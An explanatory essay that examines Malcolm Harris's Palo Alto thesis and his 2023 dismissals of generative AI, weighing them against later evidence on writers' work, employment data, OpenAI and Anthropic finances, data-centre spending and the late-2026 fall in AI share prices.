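# Malcolm Harris on the Generative AI Boom

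## Malcolm Harris and the argument of Palo Alto

Malcolm Harris (born 1988) is an American journalist and Marxist critic, and an editor at the online magazine The New Inquiry. His largest work is *Palo Alto: A History of California, Capitalism, and the World*, a 720-page book that Little, Brown published in February 2023. ChatGPT had come out less than three months earlier, so interviewers on the book tour asked Harris about generative AI, software trained on large collections of examples to produce text, images, code or other content. His answers were short and mostly dismissive, and were based on the book's theory of how Silicon Valley makes money and why its companies make enormous promises about so many of their products.

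Harris moved to Palo Alto in grade school and came to radical politics through anti-war protests, a campaign against tuition increases at the University of Maryland, and Occupy Wall Street. His first widely read essay was about student debt. He told Adrian Chen in *Malcolm Harris on Palo Alto, Political Awakenings, and Being Replaced by Robots* (2023) that the standard advice around 2010 was to borrow as much as possible, because education was the best investment a person could make. Harris objected that a growing supply of educated workers would push down their wages, while the loans were based on the assumption that those wages would keep rising. *Kids These Days* (2017) expanded this argument into an account of American millennials as human capital, meaning people's skills and education viewed as an investment that yields a return. *What's Left* (2025) weighs markets, collective action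 and communism as ways out of the climate crisis.

*Palo Alto* came between the two. Harris told Emmanuel Olunkwa, in *Malcolm Harris* (2023), that he had set out to write a communist book for which a commercial publisher would pay him enough to live on. He sold it as a part-memoir of about 80,000 words but handed in about 250,000, nearly all of them history.

### The Palo Alto System

The history starts with the stock farm for trotting horses that Leland Stanford, a railroad magnate and former governor of California, kept at Palo Alto in the late nineteenth century. The easiest thing for the farm to sell was semen from good stallions, which Harris likens to intellectual property. Buyers wanted stallions whose offspring won races, but proving that a stallion could produce winners took a long time. Its owner had to raise it, breed it and raise the offspring until they raced, paying for feed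 throughout. Trainers of the day lengthened the wait by not training horses to race until they were a couple of years old.

Stanford and his head trainer, Charles Marvin, adopted the German ideas about early schooling that also produced kindergarten. They spent heavily on training and ran their colts as fast and as young as possible. Harris described the method in 2023 on the New Republic podcast *The Politics of Everything*, hosted by Laura Marsh and Alex Pareene. Buyers would pay for a colt that was fast when young, years before anyone could know how its own foals would run. In an interview with Maris Kreizman, *Malcolm Harris on Palo Alto, the "Town That Efficiency Built"*, Harris called what the farm was producing "an optimized sense of potential".

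The sales pitch also depended on the theory that a horse's speed was hereditary and training only brought it out. Harris points out how well this theory suited a seller who could ship genetic material but whose training ground was hard to copy elsewhere. If training accounted for much of a colt's speed, the buyer was getting a less valuable horse than its speed implied.

Stanford promised that the breeding programme would make every horse in America $100 more valuable. The farm produced some remarkable animals and harmed others, but the promised rise in value did not follow. Leslie MacLeod, a racing expert who inspected the system and was mostly impressed, warned that it would ruin some good horses. Harris told Adam Willems, in The Stranger's *California Uber Alles* (2023), that the farm accepted this harm. The conversation then moved to Palo Alto's high schools, where Harris had lost friends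 and classmates. The book opens with a run of suicides among the town's young people.

Harris extends the pattern from the farm to the university. When the Stanfords' only son died as a teenager, they put the fortune meant for him into a university in his name. Its first president, David Starr Jordan, was a fish biologist and leading eugenicist who introduced the teaching of "bionomics", the study of organisms and their improvement under controlled conditions. Lewis Terman, whom Harris describes as a Jordan recruit, adapted a French intelligence test into the Stanford–Binet IQ test. Harris told Ben Tumin in *The Cursed Roots of Silicon Valley* (2023) that the aim of such testing during the First World War was to keep the supposed A-students in officer training and send the C-students to the front. As with the colts, a test ranks young people by promise, and the institution then spends on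 the promising ones. Graduates were supposed to rise in important industries, bring in other Stanford men and so raise the university's standing. Herbert Hoover, a mining engineer from the first class, was the early success.

Venture capital is the modern case. Harris gave Kreizman the example of an investor who has to place $100 million. A bookshop may be a good business, but it can't use that much money, whereas a plan to revolutionise reading worldwide can, even if the plan is terrible. If the investor makes twenty equal bets and needs only one to succeed, each plan needs a better than one-in-twenty chance (5%), and Harris's figure of one in fifteen (6.7%) is enough. This works only if a success returns at least twenty times the stake, which rules out modest businesses. Investors therefore favour expensive, fast plans that will probably fail.

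### Forces before founders

Harris told Ayana Young, in *Malcolm Harris on the Globalization of Forgetfulness*, that *Palo Alto* focuses on forces and treats people as examples of them. He said that if a given person had never lived, someone else would have filled the role. The main force is capital's search for profit, which Harris thinks explains far more about Silicon Valley than anything its founders believed.

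Harris told Tumin that Leland Stanford was the least competent of the partners who ran the railroads, and that the others made him the public face of the company so that he would take the blame. If so, talent cannot explain his fortune. Harris makes a similar argument about Apple. He told Olunkwa that its real invention was its way of putting computers together. Immigrant women filled circuit boards as piecework in suburban kitchens, whereas an older company would have needed a large plant and trained employees with benefits. The New Republic's sympathetic review finds the same idea at the centre of the book. It describes Silicon Valley's one great capitalist innovation as putting the individual forward to head off class struggle, which would make the legend of the brilliant founder a product of the system.

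Harris also applies this premise to the popular story that hippies invented the personal computer and the internet. Admirers and critics of Silicon Valley both tell this story, but they disagree about whether the hippies' individualism did any good. Harris had planned to write a version himself, but he told Marsh and Pareene that he gave it up when he found that the people in question were mostly doing war work. In his view, if someone builds nuclear missiles all day, the missiles matter more than the person's long hair or opinions.

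The military history is the strongest evidence for the premise. Silicon components from the area went into the Minuteman I nuclear missile, and local firms made the instruments for testing missile electronics. Harris calls this dependence on federal weapons spending "missile Keynesianism". On the radio programme This Is Hell!, he said that zoning rules kept the buildings low and set back behind lawns, so the centre of Cold War industry looked like a row of dentists' offices.

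Harris sees no contradiction in the fact that Palo Alto's leading men were fierce anti-communists who relied on government money. As commerce secretary in the 1920s, Hoover used the federal government to bring industry owners together to settle matters among themselves, an approach historians call the associative model. David Packard, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, later sat on the board of the Hoover Institution, the conservative research centre at Stanford, and served as Nixon's deputy secretary of defense. Student radicals understood the connection at the time. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Children of California Shall Be Our Children* highlights the book's account of their occupation of Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory, and of bombings at university computer centres from Boston to Fresno during the Vietnam War.

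Harris overreached when he told Marsh and Pareene that the internet's early use was running Iran–Contra, the Reagan administration's secret arms dealing of the mid-1980s. By then ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, had been linking research computers for about fifteen years, though the Pentagon paid for it.

### Two objections

Gary Kamiya reviewed the book for The New York Times, and Business Standard also ran the review as *Palo Alto, Marxian nightmare* (2023). Kamiya calls the book "nominally a history" but really a work of grand theory that picks the ugliest episodes of California's past and fits every fact to a conclusion known in advance. His more damaging charge is that Harris presents things with a distant or metaphorical link to capitalism as parts of its structure. The computer pioneer Doug Engelbart becomes "an especially quick colt at the Palo Alto stock farm", and Hewlett-Packard's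 test signals running through a machine are compared to a miner's water jet running through a hillside. Kamiya adds that Harris's book-length case against capitalism never mentions the tens of millions who died under the two main attempts to replace it. The Washington Examiner's *A flailing Marxist history of California, capitalist success story*, a hostile review from the right, also complains that the book flattens history and loses sight of individuals.

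Harris mocked a correction that the Times had to make about the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, but in the interview with Chen he did not answer the point about metaphor. His defence has to come from his stated method, which holds that the whole system can be found in any of its parts. He told Willems that a study of almost any town would reveal the same pattern. But if every town shows the pattern, finding it in Palo Alto is weak evidence that Palo Alto spread it. Harris also argues, without relying on the horses, that the town is important because California was the last link to close in a worldwide capitalist system.

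A narrower problem with Harris's argument is that it makes William Shockley a central figure. Shockley shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor and brought silicon to the Valley, and he was also a notorious racist. But the engineers who walked out on him in 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor could not stand him, so it seems odd to trace the character of the industry they founded back to him.

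Harris's remarks to Young suggest an answer. He was interested in Shockley less as a personality than as the product of particular forces. Both of Shockley's parents had ties to mining engineering at Stanford, and the university's psychologists tested him as a child. The engineers could loathe Shockley and still sell silicon to the same military customers. This answer works well for claims about money, but is much weaker for the claim that eugenic thinking runs through the Valley from Jordan onwards. That claim is about ideas, so it matters a good deal whom the engineers admired and whom they fled.

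The connection between the horse farm and later Palo Alto is partly literal. The land, the fortune and the university all came from Leland Stanford, and Jordan and Terman did try to sort people by supposed hereditary quality. The connection to the habits of venture capitalists is less direct. Harris concedes that nobody at Stanford University today has heard of the Palo Alto System as a way of training colts, though people there would recognise its principles at once, so investors are not copying the farm. If they behave like Leland Stanford because they too want an early return on a large outlay, then that incentive explains their behaviour, and the training of colts is only an illustration of it.

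The missile years fit the analogy worst, because the Air Force was buying parts that had to work, not paying for a young animal's potential. The analogy is useful as a guide to what to look for in a boom, namely heavy early spending, prices that run ahead of results, and damage written off as a cost. It cannot be used to determine whether a given product works, since Stanford's colts were fast even though his $100 promise failed.

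### The record on AI

Harris barely applied any of this to AI in the book itself, and his other comments on AI come from interviews. The book's last part covers 2000 to 2020, according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, and Harris told Olunkwa that the politics of AI had not figured in the writing. The exception is a passage that describes capitalism as a kind of superintelligence, a word usually used for AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Harris left out cryptocurrency on purpose, telling Willems that it was historically insignificant and would date the book.

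| Date | Source | Harris on AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023, before publication on the 14th | The Stranger | Likens press coverage of AI to the earlier coverage of crypto |
| 14 February 2023 | *Palo Alto* itself, as quoted in Kamiya's review in Business Standard | Describes capitalism as a "superintelligence" |
| Early 2023, after publication | Chen | Says AI is not "real", in the sense of having a practical economic use |
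| 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March | Tumin | Criticises the business record of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive |
| May 2023 | Olunkwa | Calls large language models "predictive language software" and corporate AI announcements appeals to the stock market |

The record contains no essay by Harris on AI, and the latest of these remarks is more than three years old. Harris had turned to the climate by 16 May 2025, when he discussed *What's Left* on the Berkeley radio station KPFA.

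## Whether generative AI is useful, and what it does to writers' work

Harris and Adrian Chen discussed AI near the end of their early-2023 conversation in Interview magazine. Chen said that critics of Silicon Valley had got better at asking about money and power, but that all this "went out the window" when ChatGPT appeared. People were saying that robots were taking their jobs, he said, when the problem was that "they're being designed to take our jobs". Without addressing the point about design, Harris talked about how quickly crypto experts had become AI experts, and said he didn't think the technology was real. When Chen questioned this, Harris said it was "not actually useful for any real practical economic purpose".

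Chen disagreed, saying that anyone who wanted to make generative AI useful could do so. "For what?" Harris asked. Chen answered deskilling, which means reorganising work to require less skill, so that cheaper or more replaceable workers can do it. Manufacturers had done this to factory work, and Chen thought companies could now do it to "content". Chen's sister, who worked in communications for nonprofits, could imagine losing her job to the software.

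Harris half conceded this. He said the goal may have been to put the people who write emails out of work, as revenge on the "wordcels", internet slang for people who are good with words and not much else. He then recalled an Isaac Asimov story, which he didn't name but whose plot is that of "The Feeling of Power" (1958), in which everyone relies on calculators and is amazed to meet someone who can add in their head. He told Chen that writers he had talked to, whom he also didn't name, expected something similar to happen with writing. Employers could use ChatGPT all day long, but they would be amazed when they finally saw a skilled writer's sentence, and would pay $100 an hour for a competent writer.

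Asimov's ending is much less encouraging. A lowly technician, Myron Aub, works out how to do arithmetic on paper, and the generals are delighted because people are cheaper and easier to replace than computers. They plan to put human pilots in missiles, and Aub kills himself. The recovered skill doesn't earn anyone a high wage, and it mainly makes people expendable.

### Three claims in one conversation

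The conversation mixes up three claims: that the tools do nothing useful, that they can't replace skilled writers, and that employers will use them against workers. Harris made the first two. The third was mainly Chen's, although Harris's joke about email writers comes close to it.

Even if the tools can't replace skilled writers, employers may still use them against workers. An employer doesn't need software that writes as well as a good writer if customers will accept something worse. The journalist Brian Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers about AI, told the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026 that generative AI is teaching people to accept lower standards, such as answers that are wrong 10% of the time. In New Labor Forum's *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, a labour historian similarly argues that employers since the industrial revolution have mostly used machines to break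 skilled work into semi-skilled work, and that AI is degrading human labour without abolishing it. Harris describes a similar pattern in his account of Apple's kitchen piecework.

It is much harder to believe both that the tools do nothing useful and that employers will use them to get rid of staff. If the software saves no labour, a company that sacks its writers still has all its writing to do, and must either hire people again or manage without it.

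Harris still had a reason to resist Chen's point. He told Young that he liked the term "criti-hype", for criticism that exaggerates how well a technology works, as its sellers do. He was talking about surveillance and advertising on social media, but a warning that ChatGPT will take everyone's job could also help to sell ChatGPT. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't show that the software fails.

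### Layoffs based on a mistake

Harris's position becomes more consistent if employers are wrong about what they are buying. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), Doctorow, a science fiction writer and activist, argues that they are. He thinks the danger comes from salesmen who persuade bosses to replace workers with systems that can't do the job. The sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED that the sales pitch relies on fear of missing out, since a manager who holds back expects competitors to race ahead.

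Some companies appear to cut jobs before checking whether AI can do the work. Kelly Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, mentions employers who fired workers and then rehired them, as one would expect if the firings had been a mistake. The essay *When the Algorithm Comes for You* reports that Jack Dorsey laid off nearly half the staff of the payments company Block and cited AI coding agents. Block's share price rose by 25% before investors could have known whether the agents were doing the laid-off employees' work. The essay uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's term "excessive automation" for cuts that eliminate jobs without making production meaningfully cheaper.

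Harris came close to this argument in May 2023, when he told Olunkwa that the technology companies' layoffs that year were signals to investors. The companies had been treating programmers like "golden geese", and wanted to show that they could still fire thousands of people whenever investors wanted. Harris wasn't talking about AI here, but the same reasoning would apply to a layoff that a company blames on AI. In that case the managers need not be mistaken. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, interviewed by Casey Newton in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, thinks a company may cut staff because it hired too many people in the pandemic, the economy is uncertain and it has some hopes for AI. The company then credits AI in its press release, since shareholders reward that explanation most.

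Bosses can harm workers with software that doesn't work, but this explains a round of layoffs better than it explains a lasting fall in the demand for writers. A company that overestimated the software will find work piling up or getting worse, and at least some such companies will hire again, perhaps on poorer terms. If the jobs don't come back for years and the writing still gets done, the most likely explanation is that the software is doing some of it.

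The argument also contradicts part of Harris's original claim. If managers can use the threat of AI to hold down wages, the software already has an economic purpose for them, even if it never produces a usable paragraph.

### The price of writing

In his old argument about student debt, Harris said that a growing supply of educated workers pushes down their pay. Software that produces passable prose affects the market for writing much as a very large class of new graduates would, so by his reasoning, writers' pay should fall. The $100 prediction implies a different future for them.

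The prediction of $100 an hour assumes that good writers will become scarce. Cheap text might first drive people out of the trade, fewer young people would then learn it, and the remaining writers could eventually charge a lot. But the society in Asimov's story had entirely forgotten arithmetic, and writers would need an income in the meantime. The prediction also assumes that buyers can recognise a well-made sentence and will lose money without one. That is plausible for a speech or a magazine essay, but less so for the emails Harris joked about or the work of the communications staff Chen was worried about.

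An essay in Public Seminar (2026) explains such predictions less flatteringly, arguing that writers, like other artists and intellectuals, tend to see their own labour as exceptional. Harris doesn't exempt writers in principle. He told Young that capitalism leaves working people no choice but to sell their time for less than it is worth. But he also described writing books as a role older than capitalism, and one he feels privileged to have. An author with a book contract is in a very different position from someone who writes a charity's newsletter.

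Even if the hourly rate reaches $100, writers may earn less. Suppose a company buys 100 hours of writing a month at $40 an hour, which comes to $4,000. It then uses software for 80 hours of routine work and hires a skilled writer for the other 20 at $100 an hour. The total paid to writers falls to $2,000. They would need 40 hours of work at the new rate to earn the original amount.

A good writer might fill the empty hours with other clients. Suppose five companies each employed one writer on these terms, paying $20,000 a month in total. After the change, the five companies together buy 100 hours for $10,000. If one writer gets all of that work, that writer's monthly income rises from $4,000 to $10,000, and the other four earn nothing. The prediction Harris passed on would then have come true for one writer, and Chen's fear would have come true for the other four.

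These numbers are invented, and they apply only if the companies' need for writing stays the same. The companies could want much more writing if it were cheaper. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Newton that AI has had this effect on engineering, giving engineers more to do. In the example, each company's need for skilled writing would have to rise from 20 hours to more than 40 before writers as a group were better off.

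### Usefulness in 2026

Harris's claim that AI has no practical economic use has not held up, and some of the best evidence against it comes from programming. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, told Platformer that software engineering as people know it is over, though Cherny expects a new profession of "builders" to create more jobs than it destroys. Unlike Cherny, Edwards has no product to promote. She thinks much of the panic over AI and jobs is overblown, and she rejects the idea that workers who lose their jobs will never work again. But she says that companies will "absolutely" be able to manage with fewer people, because those people can use AI.

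Language models can write the proofs used in formal verification, which shows mathematically that software has a certain property on every input the proof covers. Programmers usually test software on only some inputs. A computer checks each step of the proof and rejects a faulty one whoever wrote it, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's word. People write these proofs slowly, and specialists needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. A program proved free of memory errors may still do the wrong thing. AI-written proofs are also no evidence of lost jobs, because few programs had such proofs before.

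Merchant still has doubts about AI in ordinary programming. In the Carnegie Endowment interview, he asked what vulnerabilities AI-written code might introduce and how far a company can rely on its remaining engineers to find the errors. His questions concern how much the tools are worth after the expense of checking their output. They don't support Harris's stronger claim, because a tool can need a lot of supervision and still save time.

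Writing has no equivalent of the proof checker, so the evidence there is more personal. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, a novelist with seven published books and a 33-year career describes a long run of failed drafts and says that AI made writing fun again. One novelist's experience can't establish how useful the tools are to the profession, but it is one answer to Harris's "For what?" According to *What Was AI?*, also in The Yale Review, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Many of them may be playing with it or asking for things they would never have paid for, so the figure is weak evidence of economic value.

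By May 2023 Harris had already softened his position slightly. He told Olunkwa that he didn't think the tools were "very useful for many things", which allows that they may be useful for a few. He added that such programs had existed for a long time and that nobody had found anything particularly useful to do with them. He preferred to call them "predictive language software" to make them seem less magical.

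The name accurately describes only part of how developers make a chatbot. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) explains that developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text, using nearly everything on the internet. A model at this stage is bad at answering questions, because the text that follows a question on a web page is often not the answer. Developers then train it further, after which it behaves very differently. An accurate description of how software works also doesn't settle whether it is useful, since a spreadsheet could be called "adding software" and still be useful to accountants.

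Harris could answer that he means "economic" in a stricter sense. In *Slowing Our Roll on Silicon Valley* (Tumin, 2023), he says that Uber and similar companies have "never produced anything in the productive sense of the economy". Uber does transport its passengers, so he must mean something narrower than usefulness to a customer. His examples are companies that had not made a profit, and an AI company might not make one either. But Chen had asked about people's jobs, and a product that loses money can still put someone out of work.

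Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects dismissals similar to Harris's from n+1 and The New York Review of Books and treats them as a consensus on the left. But Marxists don't have to share this view. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* calls the transformer, the design behind current language models, a qualitative advance. On the Confronting Capitalism podcast, the sociologist Vivek Chibber accepts that AI may be a new type of technology but is very sceptical that it will make human work unnecessary, because people had the same fears about earlier inventions. Both positions allow criticism of employers without claiming that the software is useless.

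### Employment so far

American employment figures show little sign that employers have been replacing people on a large scale. Newton presented Edwards with two sets of figures. In May 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employment in 18 occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 0.2%, while employment elsewhere had risen by 0.8%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment in the most exposed sectors had fallen by about 1% since late 2022. Workers under 25 had suffered most, mainly because employers were not creating entry-level jobs.

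Edwards believes that AI is already destroying some jobs and creating others, but she doubts that anyone will know how many. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in the spring of 2022, and by her account the labour market peaked about three months later, before ChatGPT existed. Higher rates alone might have led companies that rely on investors' money to stop hiring. She thinks a weak labour market could explain almost everything that has happened to young workers, with AI as a partial cause for some of them.

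Employers' plans were much more dramatic than these results. The New York Review of Books cites a study of 750 business leaders in which 37% said AI had replaced some of their workers in 2023, and 44% expected it to lead to layoffs the following year. A company that replaces two people counts the same as one that replaces two thousand, so the answers are a poor guide to the number of jobs affected. They are better evidence of what employers intend, and Chen's remark about design looks sound here, because many employers do want the tools so that they need fewer people.

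The evidence is thinner for writers. The editors of n+1, which had published Harris on student debt, wrote in an essay RealClearBooks featured as *Large Language Muddle* (2025) that AI was threatening copywriters, translators and illustrators with mass unemployment. That was an opinion, and the federal figures can't settle whether it is right. They group many occupations together and count jobs, not pay, so a translator who now corrects machine output for half the old fee still counts as employed. Some of writers' losses also have causes other than AI. *"AI" Hype as Pretext for Labor Misclassification* traces television writers' decade of losses to the move from network television to streaming, and argues that talk of AI gives employers a pretext for weakening the writers' position further.

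Only Chen's part of the labour argument therefore survives, and in a modest form. Employers have a motive to use AI to make workers cheaper, some have acted on it, and the damage so far is small enough that economists can't separate it from the effect of interest rates. Harris's student-debt argument has held up better than his remarks on ChatGPT. Edwards notes that when many people compete for few jobs, employers start to ask for a master's degree or three years' experience for work that never required them. Harris had warned student borrowers about this sort of market, and they are in trouble if entry-level jobs disappear, whether because of AI or Federal Reserve policy.

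### The Recorder app

Harris himself likes Google's Recorder, a phone app that records and transcribes speech. Like ChatGPT, Recorder is language software that developers trained on large numbers of examples, though he could say that liking it is consistent with his view of ChatGPT, since Recorder writes down what a person has said and doesn't compose anything. Transcription also has an obvious economic purpose. Without an app, a journalist who interviews people for a living has to type up the recordings or pay someone else to do it.

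Recorder can also help one worker while harming another. In *How to Think About AI*, Doctorow told Democracy Now! that automation usually makes the product better when workers drive it, and usually makes more of the product when capital does. A freelance writer who chooses Recorder can use the saved hours to write a better article. If a publisher gives the app to its staff and expects more articles from them, the publisher benefits. A professional transcriber has lost a customer in both cases.

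Doctorow's distinction doesn't help the transcriber, whose customer in the first case was another worker. Harris's later work deals with conflicts between workers, though not in connection with AI. In March 2025 he told the climate news outlet Drilled that the left has to map the conflicts within the working class and stop treating it as a single interest. His example was construction workers who lobbied for gas-powered crypto mines. A writer who uses Recorder saves money that a transcriber would have earned, which is a much milder conflict of the same kind.

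## How investors profit from companies that do not

Harris expected little of the software, but in May 2023 he offered a theory about why investors would pay so much for it. Tumin had asked him why business in Palo Alto had taken a turn for the "dumb". Harris said that early in the twentieth century, Californian financiers backed farmland, water rights, films and radio, which were "real growth areas". Over the last fifteen or twenty years, people had instead got rich by selling failing businesses at the right time, or by selling promises that a company could later raise a lot of money, so the system kept rewarding founders for failing to produce anything. His example was Sam Altman, whose career he called "more or less a series of catastrophes" that had all turned out to be successes.

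The argument relies on speculative gain, which is money an investor makes by selling a stake for more than it cost, whether or not the company earns a profit. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for a tenth of a company that loses $50 million a year. The company becomes fashionable, and the investor sells the stake for $100 million. The investor has made $90 million from the buyer, while the company is still losing $50 million a year. That price values the whole company at $1 billion, so the company would have to make $50 million a year for the new owner to earn even 5% a year from profits. Without such profits, the new owner needs someone else to pay more than $100 million for the stake.

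### Old money and new

Harris discussed the older financiers again in 2023, shortly after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, in an interview with the radio host Kai Wright for WNYC Studios' *Silicon Valley’s History of Fumbles with Capitalism*. When depositors threatened to panic, A.P. Giannini, the founder of what became Bank of America, would pile gold bars in the window. Harris thinks California's banks could stay calm because they had good things to invest in, above all land, whereas Silicon Valley Bank had too many deposits and not enough places to put them. That explains only part of the collapse. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Short-term bonds would have been safer.

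The contrast between cautious financiers of the past and reckless ones today is overstated, even on Harris's own evidence. He told Wright that the capital pouring into gold-rush California led to "huge levels of speculation", and he told Tumin that Leland Stanford's railroad partners were running a pyramid scheme. Stanford's Palo Alto stock farm was already selling colts on their expected performance. In one later fraud, the Los Angeles oil company Julian Petroleum collapsed in 1927 after its managers had sold millions of unauthorised shares.

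Harris better explains why speculators have so much to work with. He told Wright that the world has too much money, and that Silicon Valley's job is to absorb it by telling an exciting story about the future. In 2023 he thought the Valley was running out of plausible stories and had fallen back on Mars colonies and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. But investors embraced the second story, and AI has since absorbed hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the Valley was nowhere near the limit that Harris thought the bank's collapse had revealed.

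### Uber, Stripe and Sam Altman

Harris told Tumin that neither Uber nor the payments company Stripe had ever made any money. For Uber this was almost right in May 2023. It had reported a net profit for 2018, but only because it gave up its Russian and South-East Asian businesses in exchange for stakes in rivals. Uber made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion, in 2023, and made $2.8 billion in 2024. Stripe, which doesn't publish full accounts, said it was profitable in 2024.

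These profits don't prove that the early losses were worthwhile. *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, a February 2026 essay in American Affairs, puts Uber's losses over its first fourteen years at $33 billion, which would take almost twelve years to earn back at its 2024 rate of profit. A company can also become profitable by charging riders more and paying drivers less, once cheap rides have weakened its competitors. But Harris had treated the lack of profit as a sign that such companies produced nothing, which doesn't necessarily follow. Amazon had no full year of profit until 2003, nine years after Jeff Bezos founded it, because it was spending heavily on warehouses and on winning customers. A company's total losses don't show whether it loses money on every sale or is building something that will later sell at a profit.

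Only the first of Altman's three main jobs fits Harris's description. In 2005 he co-founded Loopt, a location-sharing phone app that raised more than $30 million, never became very popular, and sold for about $43 million in 2012. From 2014 to 2019 he ran Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. It had backed Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe before he took over, so he can't claim much credit for its most famous successes, but it was hardly a failing business. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer calls the job "one of the most coveted seats in Silicon Valley".

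OpenAI is harder to classify. Harris told Wright that Altman had to keep smiling around the clock, or people would realise that the company wasn't worth $100 billion "because it can't actually do anything". OpenAI is now trying to raise money at twelve and a half times that valuation. Its revenue from customers reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is a better answer to Harris than the valuation, since he thinks investors pay for stories.

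Altman's career is weak evidence by Harris's own reasoning, because if founders only fill roles that capital creates, another chief executive would have raised about as much money.

### From Web3 to AI

In the interview with Chen, Harris mocked crypto experts who had specialised in Web3, a plan to rebuild online services around the technology behind cryptocurrency. He said that only two weeks later you could watch them repeat the same lines about AI. He doubted that AI and crypto differed much in economic value. In the interview with Olunkwa, he called corporate AI announcements appeals to the stock market. He gave the example of Coca-Cola's partnership with OpenAI and asked what it had to do with "making and selling sugar water".

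The speed with which the experts switched from crypto to AI is good evidence that they chase fashions, but poor evidence about AI itself, since people who chase every fashion will sometimes land on something that works. Customers also buy the two products for different reasons. Most buyers of a crypto token hope to resell it for more, while ChatGPT subscribers pay only to use the software.

Some of the industry's customers are spending investors' money. Early in 2026, New Left Review's *After AI* drew attention to Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which needs Nvidia's chips. Such sales can grow as long as investors keep paying, and can disappear when they stop.

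### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, are a good test of Harris's model because they sell similar software but have very different finances. The third-quarter figures below come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

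| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out some costs, such as stock-based pay. The revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales.

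OpenAI fits Harris's model well. It spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue in the quarter. American Affairs gives a figure of $2.25 for 2024 and a forecast of about $1.50 for 2026. If these calculations count the same costs, the ratio has not improved after two years of rapid growth. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

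American Affairs reports that OpenAI's valuation rose from $80 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in September 2025. An investor who bought at the first valuation and sold at the second would have received about six times the original stake, before accounting for dilution from any new shares. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at the $500 billion valuation.

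Harris's remark about selling promises also applies to OpenAI, which has told investors to expect revenue to triple in 2027, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), its annualized sales were the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

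Anthropic fits the model much less well. Its operating loss was about 3% of revenue, so customers now cover nearly all of its costs. OpenAI lost more in that quarter than Anthropic has in its entire history. Anthropic's early backers can still make enormous speculative gains, since the company sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. One good quarter doesn't guarantee future profits, and Anthropic's growth had slowed from 144% in the previous quarter. But the result suggests that OpenAI loses so much because of its own spending and pricing, rather than because nobody will pay for this kind of software.

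Growing AI revenue had already begun to change minds in the spring. Derek Thompson, the host of The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), had been convinced in 2025 that AI would be one of the biggest bubbles in modern capitalism. Despite the title, he was reconsidering as sales at OpenAI and Anthropic took off.

### Data centres

Harris described companies that produce nothing, whereas the AI boom has produced many buildings, chips and power stations. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) reports that the utility Entergy is building three gas-fired plants in Louisiana to power a single Meta data centre. According to New Left Review, a joint venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl owns the $30 billion site, bondholders supply most of the money, and Meta commits to a long lease. If demand for AI disappoints, this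 arrangement protects Meta and leaves lenders with more of the risk.

New Left Review cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI providers would have to take in about $650 billion a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on the spending planned for such projects. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would together take in about $108 billion a year, a sixth of that. Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI, so the industry as a whole is closer to the target.

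Leland Stanford's railroad is a closer precedent for this than Uber. Harris says its owners got rich through dubious finance, but the railroad did run trains. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) distinguishes technology bubbles that leave something behind from those that don't, and railways are clearly the first kind. New Left Review doubts that AI will leave as much. Almost three quarters of data centre investment goes on computing equipment, mostly chips that owners have to replace frequently. Many of the loans assume that a lender will refinance the whole debt after five to seven years, when the chips may be almost worthless.

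The gas plants will last much longer. Harris's known remarks on AI finance all date from 2023, but a story he told Drilled in March 2025 applies to these plants. A Shell employee had told him that when the company stops using an oil well because of climate pressure, it sells the well to someone who keeps pumping. A gas plant that outlasts its data centre could be sold in the same way.

### The autumn fall in share prices

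Shares linked to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026) that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

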